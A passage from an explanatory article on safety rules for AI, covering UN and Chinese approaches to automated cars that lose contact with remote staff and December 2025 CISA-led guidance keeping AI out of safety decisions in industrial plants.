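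The UN approach also leaves a great deal to the manufacturer. The car must respond safely when it can't continue, but the manufacturer has to justify whether the car stops in its lane or pulls over, and what it does when it loses contact with remote staff. The draft Chinese standard is more specific about loss of contact. The UN approach is reasonable for a technology that is still changing, as long as the auditors know enough to challenge a weak argument, and they should also ask how many cars could stop at once.

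### Guidance for industrial plant

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Australian, British, Canadian, German and other partners published principles on AI for operators of power stations, waterworks and factories. The principles, which aren't binding, cover *operational technology*, the computers and networks that control physical equipment.

The agencies advise that AI such as large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. They also advise operators to keep people responsible for the plant's safety, and to plan so that an AI failure does not stop critical operations or make them dangerous. This is sound advice for most process plants, where a conventional trip is available and a shutdown is usually safe, but it helps less with equipment that has no simple safe state.

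The agencies' main concern is security, which also affects the safety argument because a failure rate measured in normal operation does not account for an attacker who searches for inputs that the model misreads. Belliardi considers security standards for manufacturing that relies heavily on AI both more urgent and further behind than functional safety standards. He also notes that protecting the safety functions requires security.

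The guidance leaves the plant's operator to decide what counts as a safety decision. A model that adjusts the temperature of a chemical reactor to save energy doesn't make safety decisions as long as a separate sensor and a conventional controller shut off the heat at a fixed limit. The model does make a safety decision if it can raise that limit.
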